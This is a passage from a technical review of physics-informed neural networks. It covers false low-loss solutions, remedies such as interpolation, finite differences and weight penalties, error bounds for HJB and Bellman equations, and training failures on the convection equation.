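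The width matters more in practice. The proof adds two networks together, which makes a wider one, so it needs a class of networks with no width limit or a very high one. Langer uses the equation $u'=a$ to show that very small networks can avoid the problem. A network without a hidden layer is a straight line, and only one line fits. Two ReLU units already allow infinitely many minimisers, but those in Langer's example are fairly harmless because they run parallel to the true solution and lie below it by less than $a$ times the position of the first collocation point.

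Langer also proved that a minimiser with zero loss exists whenever the equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. For the ten-point example, the proof uses 21 hidden units, one for each value or slope to be matched. For the Burgers example of Raissi and colleagues, with 10,000 collocation points in two variables, the same formula gives about 800 million units. Fewer units could be enough, but their network had only 3,021 parameters in total. A network that small may well not have many different ways to meet 10,000 conditions exactly. It can still fail in the other way, because the staircase and the cold wire need only a few units with very large weights.

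### Integrals instead of points

In a variational PINN, the loss contains integrals of the equation against test functions, as in the weak form of Burgers' equation. The exact integrals would cover the whole region, but a computer approximates each one by a weighted sum of values at finitely many quadrature points, so the loss still omits the values between those points.

In *Variational Physics Informed Neural Networks*, Berrone, Canuto and Pintore (2022) construct a false solution of this kind for $-u''=0$ with $u(0)=u(1)=0$, whose only solution is zero. Three ReLU units sum to a function that has a triangular spike between two neighbouring quadrature points and is zero everywhere else. The spike has half-width $h$ and height $1/h$, so its area is always 1. The average absolute error over the interval is therefore also 1, even though the loss is exactly zero. If the two points are 0.1 apart,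 the spike is just over 20 high.

Trained networks showed a milder version of the problem. Berrone and colleagues minimised the loss for this equation to machine accuracy, and on coarse grids the result was still clearly different from zero. Their remedy is to replace the network, before computing the loss, by a piecewise polynomial that passes through its values at chosen nodes. They also require the test functions to satisfy an inf-sup condition,

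$$\alpha\,\lVert w\rVert\;\le\;\max_{v}\frac{a(w,v)}{\lVert v\rVert}\qquad\text{for every such polynomial } w,$$

where $v$ runs over the test functions, $a(w,v)$ is the integral form of the equation and $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. In words, every non-zero $w$ violates the zero-data equation against at least one test function, by an amount proportional to its size. A false solution then has nowhere to hide.

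With this change, the trained results were zero to numerical precision on every grid, and Berrone and colleagues proved an error bound for more general problems. The bound applies to the polynomial and does not constrain the network between the nodes. When the true solution was smooth, their networks trained without interpolation were more accurate, even though they have no such guarantee.

### What finite differences fix

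Instead of differentiating the network, a finite-difference PINN estimates the slope from the network's values at neighbouring grid points. For the decay equation with grid spacing 0.1, the residual becomes

$$\frac{u(t_i)-u(t_{i-1})}{0.1}+u(t_i).$$

Setting this residual to zero gives $u(t_i)=u(t_{i-1})/1.1$, which together with $u(0)=1$ fixes the value at every grid point. At $t=0.5$ the value is $1.1^{-5}\approx0.621$, close to the true 0.607. The function that drops to zero before $t=0.1$ now has a residual of $-10$ at the first point, and its average squared residual over the ten points is 10 instead of 0.

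Langer proved in general that every minimiser of the finite-difference loss agrees on the grid with a minimiser of the classical finite-difference problem. If that problem has a unique solution and the loss can reach zero, all zero-loss networks have the same grid values. In an ordinary PINN, two minimisers can differ even at the collocation points, as the parallel lines for $u'=a$ do. The finite-difference loss still does not constrain the network between grid points. Adding any multiple of $\sin(10\pi t)$ leaves the loss unchanged, so there are again infinitely many minimisers. The method also has the discretisation error of the classical scheme, here 0.014 at $t=0.5$, and needs a grid, which PINNs were meant to avoid.

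Langer compared the two versions on the equation $-\Delta u=1$, which describes a stretched membrane under an even load. The membrane was a square, fixed along its edges and along a slit from the middle of one side to the centre. An ordinary PINN with the boundary values built into its form reached a loss of $5.9\times10^{-8}$, but the slit had little effect on the function it learned. The nearest collocation points were 0.05 from the slit, so the loss did not constrain how the function fell to zero in between. Another PINN, trained with a penalty for the boundary values instead, gave a reasonable approximation with a loss more than a hundred times higher. The finite-difference PINN recovered the solution.

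The advantage does not hold for every equation. On a Schrödinger equation, the finite-difference version had a relative error of 6.4% despite using a deeper network and far more training steps than the ordinary PINN, which had a relative error of 3.3%.

### Penalising large weights

Every false solution that squeezes a drop, step or spike of fixed size into an ever smaller gap needs ever larger weights. Doumèche and colleagues turn this into a remedy. They add a ridge penalty, the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters:

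$$L_{\text{ridge}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda_{\text{ridge}}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Most deep-learning software already offers this penalty under the name weight decay. It works because small parameters force a smooth function. For a tanh network with $H$ hidden layers of $D$ units, Doumèche and colleagues proved that the network's values and its derivatives up to order $K$ never exceed

$$C\,(D+1)^{HK+1}\,(1+\lVert\theta\rVert)^{HK}\,\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

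where $C$ depends only on $K$ and $H$. With bounded parameters, the residual cannot change much between closely spaced points, so the sampled loss approximates the true one.

The penalty must also fade as the number of points grows, since otherwise it would permanently pull the network away from the solution. Let $n$ be the number of collocation points or of boundary points, whichever is smaller. The consistency theorem sets

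$$\lambda_{\text{ridge}}=n^{-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{12+4H\bigl(1+(2+H)q\bigr)}.$$

The number $q$ is the degree of the equation, which is the largest total of factors and derivatives in any one term. The term $u\,u_x$ has two factors and one derivative, so it counts as 3. The theorem assumes at least two hidden layers, randomly drawn points, boundary values without jumps, and a residual that is a polynomial in $u$ and its derivatives. Linear equations, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations all have polynomial residuals. Under these assumptions, as $n$ grows, the true loss of the minimising networks tends, with probability 1, to the lowest value that any network of that size can approach. If the width grows too, the loss tends to the lowest value over all smooth functions.

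For the Navier–Stokes equations $q=3$, and with two hidden layers $\kappa=1/116$. This exponent describes how fast the penalty shrinks as points are added, but the theorem gives no rate for the loss itself. With a million points $\lambda_{\text{ridge}}$ is still 0.89, and reducing it to 0.1 would take $10^{116}$ points.

The decay equation shows the effect of such a heavy penalty. Here $q=2$ and $\kappa=1/84$, so with 10,000 points $\lambda_{\text{ridge}}\approx0.90$. A network with all parameters at zero satisfies the equation and misses only the initial value, which gives a total loss of 1. The penalised minimiser's loss is therefore at most 1, so its squared parameters add up to at most $1/0.90\approx1.1$. The slope of a tanh network with two hidden layers is no larger than the product of the sizes of its three weight matrices, which is then at most 0.23. The true solution starts with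 a slope of $-1$ and falls by 0.63 over the interval, so the minimiser is far from it. About $10^{40}$ points would be needed before this bound allowed a slope of 1. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many points, and its recipe is useless at any realistic number.

Doumèche and colleagues acknowledge that their exponent may be far from the best because it has to work for a very broad class of equations. In their own experiment they used $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 points and which the theorem does not cover. For practical use, they suggest computing the residual at fresh points, comparing it with the training loss, and choosing the smallest ridge penalty that keeps the two close. With ten random fresh points, this check misses a drop of width 0.01 about 90% of the time, while with a thousand it misses the drop about once in 23,000 trials.

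Langer leaves open whether a ridge penalty also makes the minimiser unique. The consistency result does not require a unique minimiser, because it holds for every sequence of minimising networks.

### From a small true loss to the solution

The ridge theorem guarantees a small residual across the whole region, which is still not the same as a small error. Doumèche and colleagues give the example

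$$x\,u'(x)=0\ \text{ on } (-1,1),\qquad u(1)=1,$$

whose only differentiable solution is the constant 1. The functions $\tanh(px)$ come close to satisfying $u(1)=1$, and their average squared residual is about $0.21/p$, so the true loss tends to zero as $p$ grows. In the limit, however, they equal $-1$ on the left half of the interval. The jump at $x=0$ costs almost nothing because the equation multiplies the slope by $x$.

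To rule out such jumps, Doumèche and colleagues add a second penalty, called a Sobolev penalty, on the average squared size of the network and its derivatives up to order $m+1$. The squared slope of $\tanh(px)$, integrated over the interval, grows like $4p/3$, so this penalty excludes these functions even though the residual does not. The ridge penalty is still needed because software computes the Sobolev penalty at the same finite set of points, so it would also miss a steep drop between them.

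With both the ridge and Sobolev penalties, the minimising networks and their derivatives up to order $m$ converge to the solution and its derivatives. The proof covers only linear equations with a unique solution that has $m+1$ square-integrable derivatives, where $m$ is at least the order of the equation and at least half the number of variables, rounded down. This smoothness requirement excludes a sharp front carried along by the linear advection equation. The limits must also be taken in a fixed order, with the number of points growing first, then the width, and the Sobolev weight shrinking to zero last. For the two-variable heat equation and two hidden layers, the ridge exponent falls to 1/148.

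Measured data make it possible to bound how fast the error shrinks. Here $n$ now counts noisy measurements, and the equation is assumed to be linear but may be slightly wrong. With suitable weights, the average squared error at places like those measured is at most a constant times $\log^2(n)/\sqrt n$, once the numbers of collocation and boundary points and the width have gone to infinity. Doumèche and colleagues tested this on an advection equation that omitted a small ripple in the true function. The squared error fell roughly like $n^{-0.69}$, faster than the bound requires, and from 17 measurements onwards the network was more accurate than the equation alone.

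That result requires the Sobolev penalty. For an advection model, they showed that a network with only the ridge penalty can end up ignoring the data. It fits each measurement with an ever-thinner ridge along the direction of travel and follows the equation's prediction everywhere else.

### Minimisers and trained networks

All these theorems concern networks that minimise the loss or come arbitrarily close to doing so, and Doumèche and colleagues deliberately leave the optimisation procedure unspecified. Their counterexamples prove that disastrous networks with almost no loss exist, but gradient descent from small random weights may never reach a weight of 200 on a single unit. Raissi and colleagues' accurate Burgers solution, trained without a ridge penalty, is evidence that training often finds a better network. Conversely, the consistency theorems guarantee nothing about a network stuck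 at a poor local minimum.

*Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025) avoids the second difficulty for linear equations by rewriting the penalised problem as a kernel method. This is a kind of regression whose minimiser a computer can find by solving a system of linear equations, without gradient descent.

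## How far from the true solution can a small residual leave the network?

Even when the residual is small at every point, not only at the collocation points, the network can still be far from the true solution. How far depends on the equation and on how one measures the size of the residual.

### Equations that amplify errors

Consider

$$u'(t)=10\,u(t),\qquad u(0)=0,$$

whose only solution is zero. Suppose training produces a function $v$ with the correct starting value and a constant residual of 0.001, so that $v'-10v=0.001$. Then

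$$v(t)=0.0001\,\bigl(e^{10t}-1\bigr),$$

which reaches 2.2 at time 1. The equation $u'=-10u$ with $u(0)=0$ also has zero as its only solution, but there the same residual gives $v(t)=0.0001\,(1-e^{-10t})$, which never exceeds 0.0001. The two functions have the same training loss, one in a million, yet by time 1 their errors differ by a factor of 22,000.

The residual acts like a small push at every moment. Under $u'=au$, a push at time $s$ has grown or shrunk by the factor $e^{a(t-s)}$ by time $t$. Adding up the pushes gives

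$$|v(t)-u(t)|\;\le\;e^{at}\,|v(0)-u(0)|+\frac{e^{at}-1}{a}\,\max|r|.$$

An inequality like this, which bounds the error by a constant times the residual, is called a stability estimate. It must specify its norms, the ways it measures a function's size. Here the residual's norm is its largest absolute value. At time 1 the constant is about 2,200 for $a=10$, 0.63 for the decay equation and 0.1 for $a=-10$. The line $1-t$, tried earlier as a solution of the decay equation, had a residual of up to 1 and an error of 0.37, within the bound of 0.63.

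For some equations, no finite constant bounds the error in terms of the residual. One example is the heat equation run backwards, which is used to recover an earlier temperature from a later one. On a rod of length 1, a ripple with $k$ half-waves grows by a factor of $e^{k^2\pi^2t}$ over a time $t$. Since $k$ has no upper limit, even a very small residual can produce a large error if it contains a fine enough ripple.

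### The bound of Mishra and Molinaro

Mishra and Molinaro (2020), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general bound for PINNs. They assume that the equation has a unique solution $u$ and a stability estimate with constant $C_{\text{pde}}$. Their bound is

$$\text{error}\;\le\;C_{\text{pde}}\,\mathcal{E}_T\;+\;C_{\text{pde}}\,C_{\text{quad}}^{1/p}\,N^{-\alpha/p}.$$

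The training error $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the $p$-th root of the loss, usually with $p=2$. The last term accounts for the difference between the residual at the $N$ sampled points and the residual over the whole region, and $\alpha$ depends on how the points are chosen. The formula must be modified for randomly placed points, because training makes the residuals at those points depend on one another.

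The proof starts from the fact that the true solution has zero residual, so the network's residual is the difference between what the equation gives for the network and what it gives for the solution. The stability estimate turns that difference into a bound on the error, and a standard result on numerical integration gives the last term of the bound. The argument uses no special property of neural networks, so the bound holds for any sufficiently smooth candidate, trained or not.

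Mishra and Molinaro work out the constants for heat equations with a reaction term, conservation laws with viscosity (including Burgers' equation), and the Euler equations for incompressible flow. They expect the method to extend to most standard linear equations, such as the wave and Maxwell equations, and to several nonlinear ones, provided the solutions are smooth.

A user needs $C_{\text{pde}}$ and $C_{\text{quad}}$ as well as the loss to compute the bound. $C_{\text{pde}}$ can depend on the derivatives of both the trained network and the unknown solution. $C_{\text{quad}}$ depends on how sharply the residual varies, and it may grow as points are added. $C_{\text{quad}}$ is very large for the functions in the previous section that drop steeply between two points.

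The constants can also be far too pessimistic. For the heat equation $u_t=\Delta u+f(u)$ up to time $T$, where $f$ changes by at most $C_f$ per unit of $u$, the constant is

$$\sqrt{T+(1+2C_f)\,T^2e^{(1+2C_f)T}}.$$

At $T=1$ the bound's constant factor is 1.9 without a reaction and about 166,000 for $f(u)=10u$. But with that same reaction on a rod of length 1 whose ends are kept at zero, heat conduction damps every disturbance at a rate of at least $\pi^2\approx9.87$, which almost cancels the growth rate of 10. If the initial and boundary values are exact, the root-mean-square error at time 1 is then at most 1.07 times the largest root-mean-square residual at any moment. In Mishra and Molinaro's test on the plain heat equation, the bound was almost a thousand times the actual error, although both fell in the same way as training points were added. Across 360 network settings, lower training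 error was closely associated with lower true error, which supports using the residual to choose between networks on this well-behaved equation.

For Burgers' equation, the constant in the error bound grows exponentially with the steepest slope of the solution. Mishra and Molinaro tested this by lowering the viscosity, which makes the front steeper. The error rose from 1.0% to 11% and then, with no viscosity, to 23%. When the initial values produced a rarefaction instead of a shock, the error stayed between 1.2% and 2.2%. This pattern fits the bound, but it doesn't show that amplification caused the larger errors, because the training error in the shock problem also rose, from 0.0005 to 0.08. The error per unit of residual therefore fell. The networks did badly on the shock at least partly because training could no longer make the residual small.

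### Control problems in many dimensions

In a control problem, the value function $u(x,t)$ gives the lowest expected cost obtainable from state $x$ at time $t$. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation,

$$u_t+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u+\min_m\bigl[c(x,m,t)+\nabla u\cdot m\bigr]=0,\qquad u(x,T)=g(x).$$

Here $m$ is the velocity the controller chooses, $c$ is the cost per unit of time, $\sigma$ is the strength of random noise and $g$ is the cost at the final time. Taking the minimum balances an action's immediate cost against its effect on later costs. Related equations define a controller's safe states. The state may have hundreds of components, which rules out conventional grids and makes PINNs attractive.

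Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, asked which norm of the residual controls the error here. The $L^p$ norm is

$$\lVert r\rVert_p=\Bigl(\int|r|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The usual squared loss corresponds to $p=2$. As $p$ grows, large values count for more, and the limit, the $L^\infty$ norm, is the largest absolute value. Suppose the residual is 100 on one millionth of a region of volume 1 and zero elsewhere. Its $L^2$ norm is 0.1, its $L^8$ norm is about 18, and its $L^\infty$ norm is 100.

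In high dimensions, even a wide patch takes up a tiny share of the volume. A cube half as wide as the region in each of $n$ directions fills only $2^{-n}$ of it. A residual of size $M$ on that cube has an $L^p$ norm of $M\,2^{-n/p}$. With $n=100$, the norm is about $10^{-15}M$ for $p=2$ but $M/2$ for $p=100$, which suggests that $p$ has to grow with the dimension.

Wang and colleagues' positive theorem covers costs that are powers of the control effort. For quadratic costs in high dimensions, it requires an exponent $p$ above $n/2$ for the equation's residual and one above $n^2/2$ for the final condition's residual. Once both residuals are small enough, the error over any bounded region is at most a constant times their sum. This includes the error in the gradient of $u$, from which the controller computes its action. In 100 dimensions the two exponents are about 50 and 5,000, so in practice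 the theorem requires something close to the largest residual to be small.

By their negative theorem, for every $p$ from 1 to $n/4$ there is an HJB equation for which a smooth function can meet the final condition exactly and have an $L^p$ residual as small as one likes, while its error is as large as one likes. This range includes the usual squared loss once $n$ is at least 8. The result still holds if the error is measured in a different $L^r$ norm.

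The control problem explains the contrast. A candidate with residual $\rho(x,t)$ is the exact value function of an altered problem in which the cost per unit of time is lower by $\rho$. If $|\rho|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere, the total cost of any strategy changes by at most $\varepsilon T$, and so does the lowest cost. When the final condition holds exactly, this gives a stability estimate in the $L^\infty$ norm with the modest constant $T$.

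A small $L^2$ norm, by contrast, allows a very large reward in a very small region. Take $n=100$, $T=1$, $\sigma^2=2$, an effort cost of $|m|^2/4$ and no final cost, so that the true value is zero everywhere. Let $\rho=25{,}000$ inside a ball of radius 1/2 and zero outside. The ball's volume is so small that the $L^2$ norm of $\rho$ is about $3\times10^{-31}$. Keeping the state inside the ball against the noise has an effort cost of about 12,600 per unit of time, so a controller that stays there gains a net 12,400 or so. The altered value function at the centre of the ball is therefore below $-12{,}000$ at time 0. It is also thousands below zero at a distance of 10, because the effort cost of travelling to the ball is small compared with the reward. An optimal controller would therefore go to the ball, even though a random sample would almost never land in it.

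### Training on the worst points

Wang and colleagues therefore train against the largest residual. Each round starts with random points in the region and at the final time. The algorithm moves every point 20 times in a direction that increases the squared residual there:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,r(x)^2\bigr),\qquad\eta=0.05.$$

It then holds the points fixed and updates the network to reduce the squared residuals there. The procedure resembles adversarial training, in which an image classifier is trained on images altered to make it misclassify them.

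They tested it on a quadratic control problem with a known solution, for which the HJB equation is $u_t+\Delta u-|\nabla u|^2=0$. The baselines included an ordinary PINN and three refinements that change the sampling, the training procedure or the loss but keep the $L^2$ norm. The table gives relative errors for the values alone and for values and gradients together.

| Method | Values, $n=100$ | With gradients | Values, $n=250$ | With gradients |
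|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PINN | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Adaptive time sampling | 3.05% | 13.63% | 7.18% | 18.38% |
| Learning-rate annealing | 11.09% | 33.61% | 6.94% | 18.47% |
| Curriculum regularisation | 3.40% | 9.53% | 6.72% | 17.52% |
| Worst-case training | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

On three other 100-dimensional HJB equations, worst-case training again had the lowest error, between 0.15% and 0.61%, compared with 0.37% to 1.06% for the best baseline on each equation.

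Raising $p$ in the ordinary loss did not work. In 100 dimensions, the $L^4$ loss gave an error of 2.42%, the $L^8$ loss 54% and the $L^{16}$ loss 113%. With a large $p$, a few randomly drawn points dominate the loss, so its estimate is very noisy and training converges poorly. The theorem guarantees a small error if the $L^p$ residual is small, but it does not provide a way to make the residual small. Worst-case training also needs carefully chosen settings. With steps of 0.2 instead of 0.05, its error was 8.8%, worse than the ordinary PINN's.

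The gains are large, but they are weaker evidence about the norm than they seem. All methods ran for the same number of rounds, but worst-case training took 20 extra search steps in each round. The training points were drawn from a normal distribution and the test points from the unit cube. In 100 dimensions, a training point has a probability of about $10^{-47}$ of landing in that cube. The search moves points far from where they were drawn, which may have helped regardless of the norm. The ordinary PINN also did not show the extreme failure in the theorem. Its $L^2$ loss was still 0.041 at the end of training, and its error in the values was only a few per cent.

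### Other ways to control the error

A squared loss can be enough if the residual cannot form narrow spikes. If the residual's slope never exceeds $S$, a peak of height $M$ must have a base at least $2M/S$ wide. In one dimension, a peak away from the edges therefore adds at least $2M^3/(3S)$ to the integral of the squared residual, so a small integral rules out a high peak. Nakano (2026) uses an inequality of this type in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations*. By limiting the size of the network's derivatives, Nakano converts a squared residual at random points into a bound on the largest residual, and then into an error bound that holds with high probability.

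If only the slope is limited, the conversion requires a much smaller residual in many dimensions, because the lower bound on the integral is proportional to $M^{n+2}/S^n$. In 100 dimensions, halving the guaranteed bound on the peak requires the integral of the squared residual to be about $5\times10^{30}$ times smaller. Limits on higher derivatives improve the rate, but the true solution must then be smooth enough to satisfy them.

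Policy iteration avoids the minimum in the HJB equation by fixing a control rule, solving the resulting linear equation for its cost, improving the rule and repeating. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2025) proves an error bound for this method using an $L^p$ residual with $p$ larger than the dimension. In its experiments, as the problems got harder, solving the linear equations became markedly more reliable than minimising the full HJB residual. *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) proves an $L^2$ bound for a variant in which the controller deliberately explores, provided that a contraction factor stays below 1 so that errors from earlier rounds shrink. *KP-PINNs* (2025) changes the loss norm instead and proves stability for HJB equations and a class of linear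 equations.

The choice of norm still matters after the equation is discretized on a grid. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) shows that the same tolerance on the largest residual controls the largest error on every grid. For the corresponding bound in the squared norm, the tolerance must shrink as the grid gets finer, by a factor that can grow exponentially in the inverse of the grid spacing. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) also uses bounds on the residual at every point, from which it derives certified error bounds for HJB and related equations.

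### The Bellman error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, has a counterpart in discrete steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, where each further step reduces a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma<1$. The value satisfies the Bellman equation,

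$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $s',a'$ are the next state and action. For an estimate $Q$, the left side minus the right side is the Bellman error $\epsilon$, which plays the role of the residual. The value error is $\Delta=Q-Q^\pi$.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined how well the Bellman error measures the value error. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one gives

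$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(s',a')\bigr].$$

Errors of the same sign at successive steps therefore largely cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of $100-99=1$. If the value error alternates between $1$ and $-1$ from step to step, the Bellman error has size $1+0.99=1.99$, about twice as large, even though the estimate is 100 times closer to the truth.

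Applying the formula repeatedly gives $\Delta=\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon'+\gamma^2\epsilon''+\cdots$ in expectation, where the primes mark later steps. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which leads to the bounds

$$\frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1+\gamma}\;\le\;\max|\Delta|\;\le\;\frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The upper bound is a stability estimate. The same inequalities hold for discount-weighted averages over the states and actions that the policy visits. For $\gamma=0.99$, a Bellman error of 1 allows any value error between about 0.5 and 100. This wide range matters less if the values are used only to rank actions, because adding 100 to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged.

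The guarantee disappears when the data are incomplete. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain one step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but nothing that follows. Setting $Q(s_0)=C$ and $Q(s_1)=C/\gamma$ makes the Bellman error in the data zero for any $C$. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such solutions exist whenever the policy would reach a state and action missing from the data. PINNs have the same problem between collocation points, but their users can compute the residual at any new point from the known equation, while a reinforcement learner usually needs new experience.

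### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then trained networks to predict the values of expert policies for simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the network to reduce the squared Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation computes the right side of the Bellman equation from a frozen copy of the network, trains the network to match it, and then updates the copy. A Monte Carlo method trains the network on the total rewards the policy actually obtained.

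On a million steps of data collected by the expert policy itself, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error of the three methods and usually the highest value error. But among networks trained by the same method, the two errors were strongly correlated. The Bellman error was therefore misleading mainly for comparing methods, and could still serve as a training objective on such data.

Residual minimisation did much worse on data from noisy versions of the policy. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the policy chose a random action 10% of the time and slightly perturbed its other actions. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a fraction of the average true value for two of the five robots.

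| Robot and noise | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 46 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 138 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

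Fitted Q-evaluation had a lower value error than residual minimisation on every noisy dataset for all five robots, despite its far larger Bellman errors. Residual minimisation can reduce its loss by changing the value of the next state, which the data may not constrain. Fitted Q-evaluation prevents this by computing that value with a frozen copy of the network. It still depends on the network making reasonable predictions for actions missing from the data, and earlier studies found that it can diverge when those predictions are poor. Its own loss was no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy.

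### Random environments and better policies

The simulated robots moved deterministically, but random transitions add a further difficulty, known as double sampling. Suppose the true value of a state is 0, there is no immediate reward, and the next state is worth $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Bellman error of the true values is zero, but the squared difference between the two sides for each observed step is $0.99^2\approx0.98$. Training on these squared differences favours estimates that vary little from state to state, even if they are wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a remedy from 2008, in which a second function learns to predict the right side of the equation. The algorithm uses this function's loss to estimate the part due to chance, then subtracts it. This corrects the bias but does not make up for experience missing from the data.

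Other work measures the quality of the resulting policy instead of the accuracy of its values. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, found that policies trained to increase the average value directly did much better than policies trained to reduce a Bellman residual. In their setting, the residual was informative only when the training data resembled what an optimal policy would encounter. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), which examines using Bellman errors to choose among trained models, bounds the loss in policy performance in terms of the error in the values. An accurate value function is therefore enough for a good policy, even though a small Bellman error may not be.

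### Which norm and which equation

A small residual implies a small error when the equation has a stability estimate in the norm that training has made small, with a constant that isn't too large. For the ordinary heat equation with accurate initial and boundary values, the squared norm is enough. For HJB equations in many dimensions, the safe choice is the largest residual over the whole region, or a squared residual together with strong limits on the derivatives. For the value of a fixed policy, the Bellman error must be small either at its largest over all states and actions or on average over those that the policy visits.

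The constant determines how small training must make the residual to guarantee a given accuracy. The table gives the largest residual that guarantees an error of at most 0.01 when the initial or final conditions hold exactly.

| Problem | Largest residual allowed |
|---|---|
| $u'=-10u$ up to time 1 | 0.1 |
| HJB equation with $T=1$ | 0.01 |
| Bellman equation with $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.0001 |
| $u'=10u$ up to time 1 | 0.0000045 |

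## Why does training settle on wrong solutions in practice?

An optimiser won't necessarily find a false solution just because one exists, but in experiments training often ends on a wrong function, even for equations whose exact solution fits on one line. Researchers broadly agree on what these failures look like but disagree about their cause.

### The convection equation

The common test case is

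$$u_t+50\,u_x=0,\qquad u(x,0)=\sin x,$$

for $x$ between 0 and $2\pi$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, with equal values required at the two ends. The equation moves the sine wave to the right at speed 50 without changing its shape, so the solution is $\sin(x-50t)$. Since whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other, the wave goes round about eight times. A trained network often reproduces it near $t=0$ and outputs roughly zero over the rest of the region. The zero function satisfies the equation everywhere and has equal values at both ends. Only the initial condition contradicts it.

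A small family of candidates shows why training tends towards zero. Let the candidate be $A\sin(x-ct)$, a wave with adjustable height $A$ and speed $c$. With equal penalty weights and averages over the whole region, its loss is

$$L=\tfrac12A^2(50-c)^2+\tfrac12(1-A)^2.$$

For a given speed, the best height is $1/\bigl(1+(50-c)^2\bigr)$.

| Speed of the candidate | Best height | Loss at that height |
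|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.4998 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 45 | 0.04 | 0.481 |
| 49 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

An optimiser that starts far from speed 50 can quickly lower the loss by flattening the wave. Once the wave is flat, its speed hardly affects the loss, so the optimiser gets almost no guidance towards 50. If the equation's speed were 1, a motionless wave would be only one unit from the correct speed and the problem would be easy. A real network can bend and fade a wave as well as move it, so this family of waves is only a simplified model.

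In 2021, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues published the first systematic account of the failure, *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. They trained networks with four layers of 50 units on waves of different speeds, using at least ten random starts and a range of learning rates. Errors were small for slow waves, but the relative error approached 100% at speeds above 10.

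They then used a curriculum, training the same kind of network on a slow wave first and raising the speed in stages, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights.

| Speed | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The network was therefore large enough to represent the solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the equation term makes the loss hard to minimise, and that at high speeds the optimiser gets stuck in a local minimum with a high loss.

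They also divided the time interval into windows and trained on one window after another, using the prediction at the end of each as the initial condition for the next. With ten windows and the same total number of collocation points, the error fell from 74% to 10.5% at speed 30 and from 83% to 24% at speed 40. Twenty windows were less effective than ten at speed 30, with an error of 21%. On a reaction equation, discussed below, ten windows reduced the error from 98% to 7%.

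### Unequal loss terms

One explanation is that the terms of the loss are imbalanced. For a motionless wave of height 1/2 in the family above, the equation term has a slope of 1,250 with respect to the height, while the initial-condition term has a slope of only $-0.5$. Gradient descent therefore flattens the wave, because the initial-condition term pushes the height up only weakly. *Stability in Training PINNs for Stiff PDEs* (2024) lists the need to balance several terms as one cause of poor convergence.

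Changing the penalty weights tests whether imbalance between them causes the failure. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues varied the weight on the equation term at speed 30, the error changed a little but stayed high. A small weight made the loss surface smoother, but the network no longer satisfied the equation. In the toy family, the initial condition would need a weight of 2,500 for the best motionless wave to keep half its height. Imbalance may well contribute to the failure, but choosing a better fixed weight did not eliminate it in these experiments.

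### Information that fails to spread

For this problem, an ordinary PINN has prescribed values only at $t=0$. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the correct solution has to spread from these points into the interior during training. If the network settles on zero at later times before the correct solution reaches them, the two solutions meet in a narrow strip, called a barrier, where the residual is very large.

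Their evidence came from runs at two speeds. At speed 10, the loss and the error fell together. At speed 50, the loss fell steadily while the error stayed flat, and the residuals grew more uneven, with very large values in the narrow region where the wave stopped spreading. This supports their description of the failure, but it does not establish whether the barrier stops training or forms because training has stopped for another reason.

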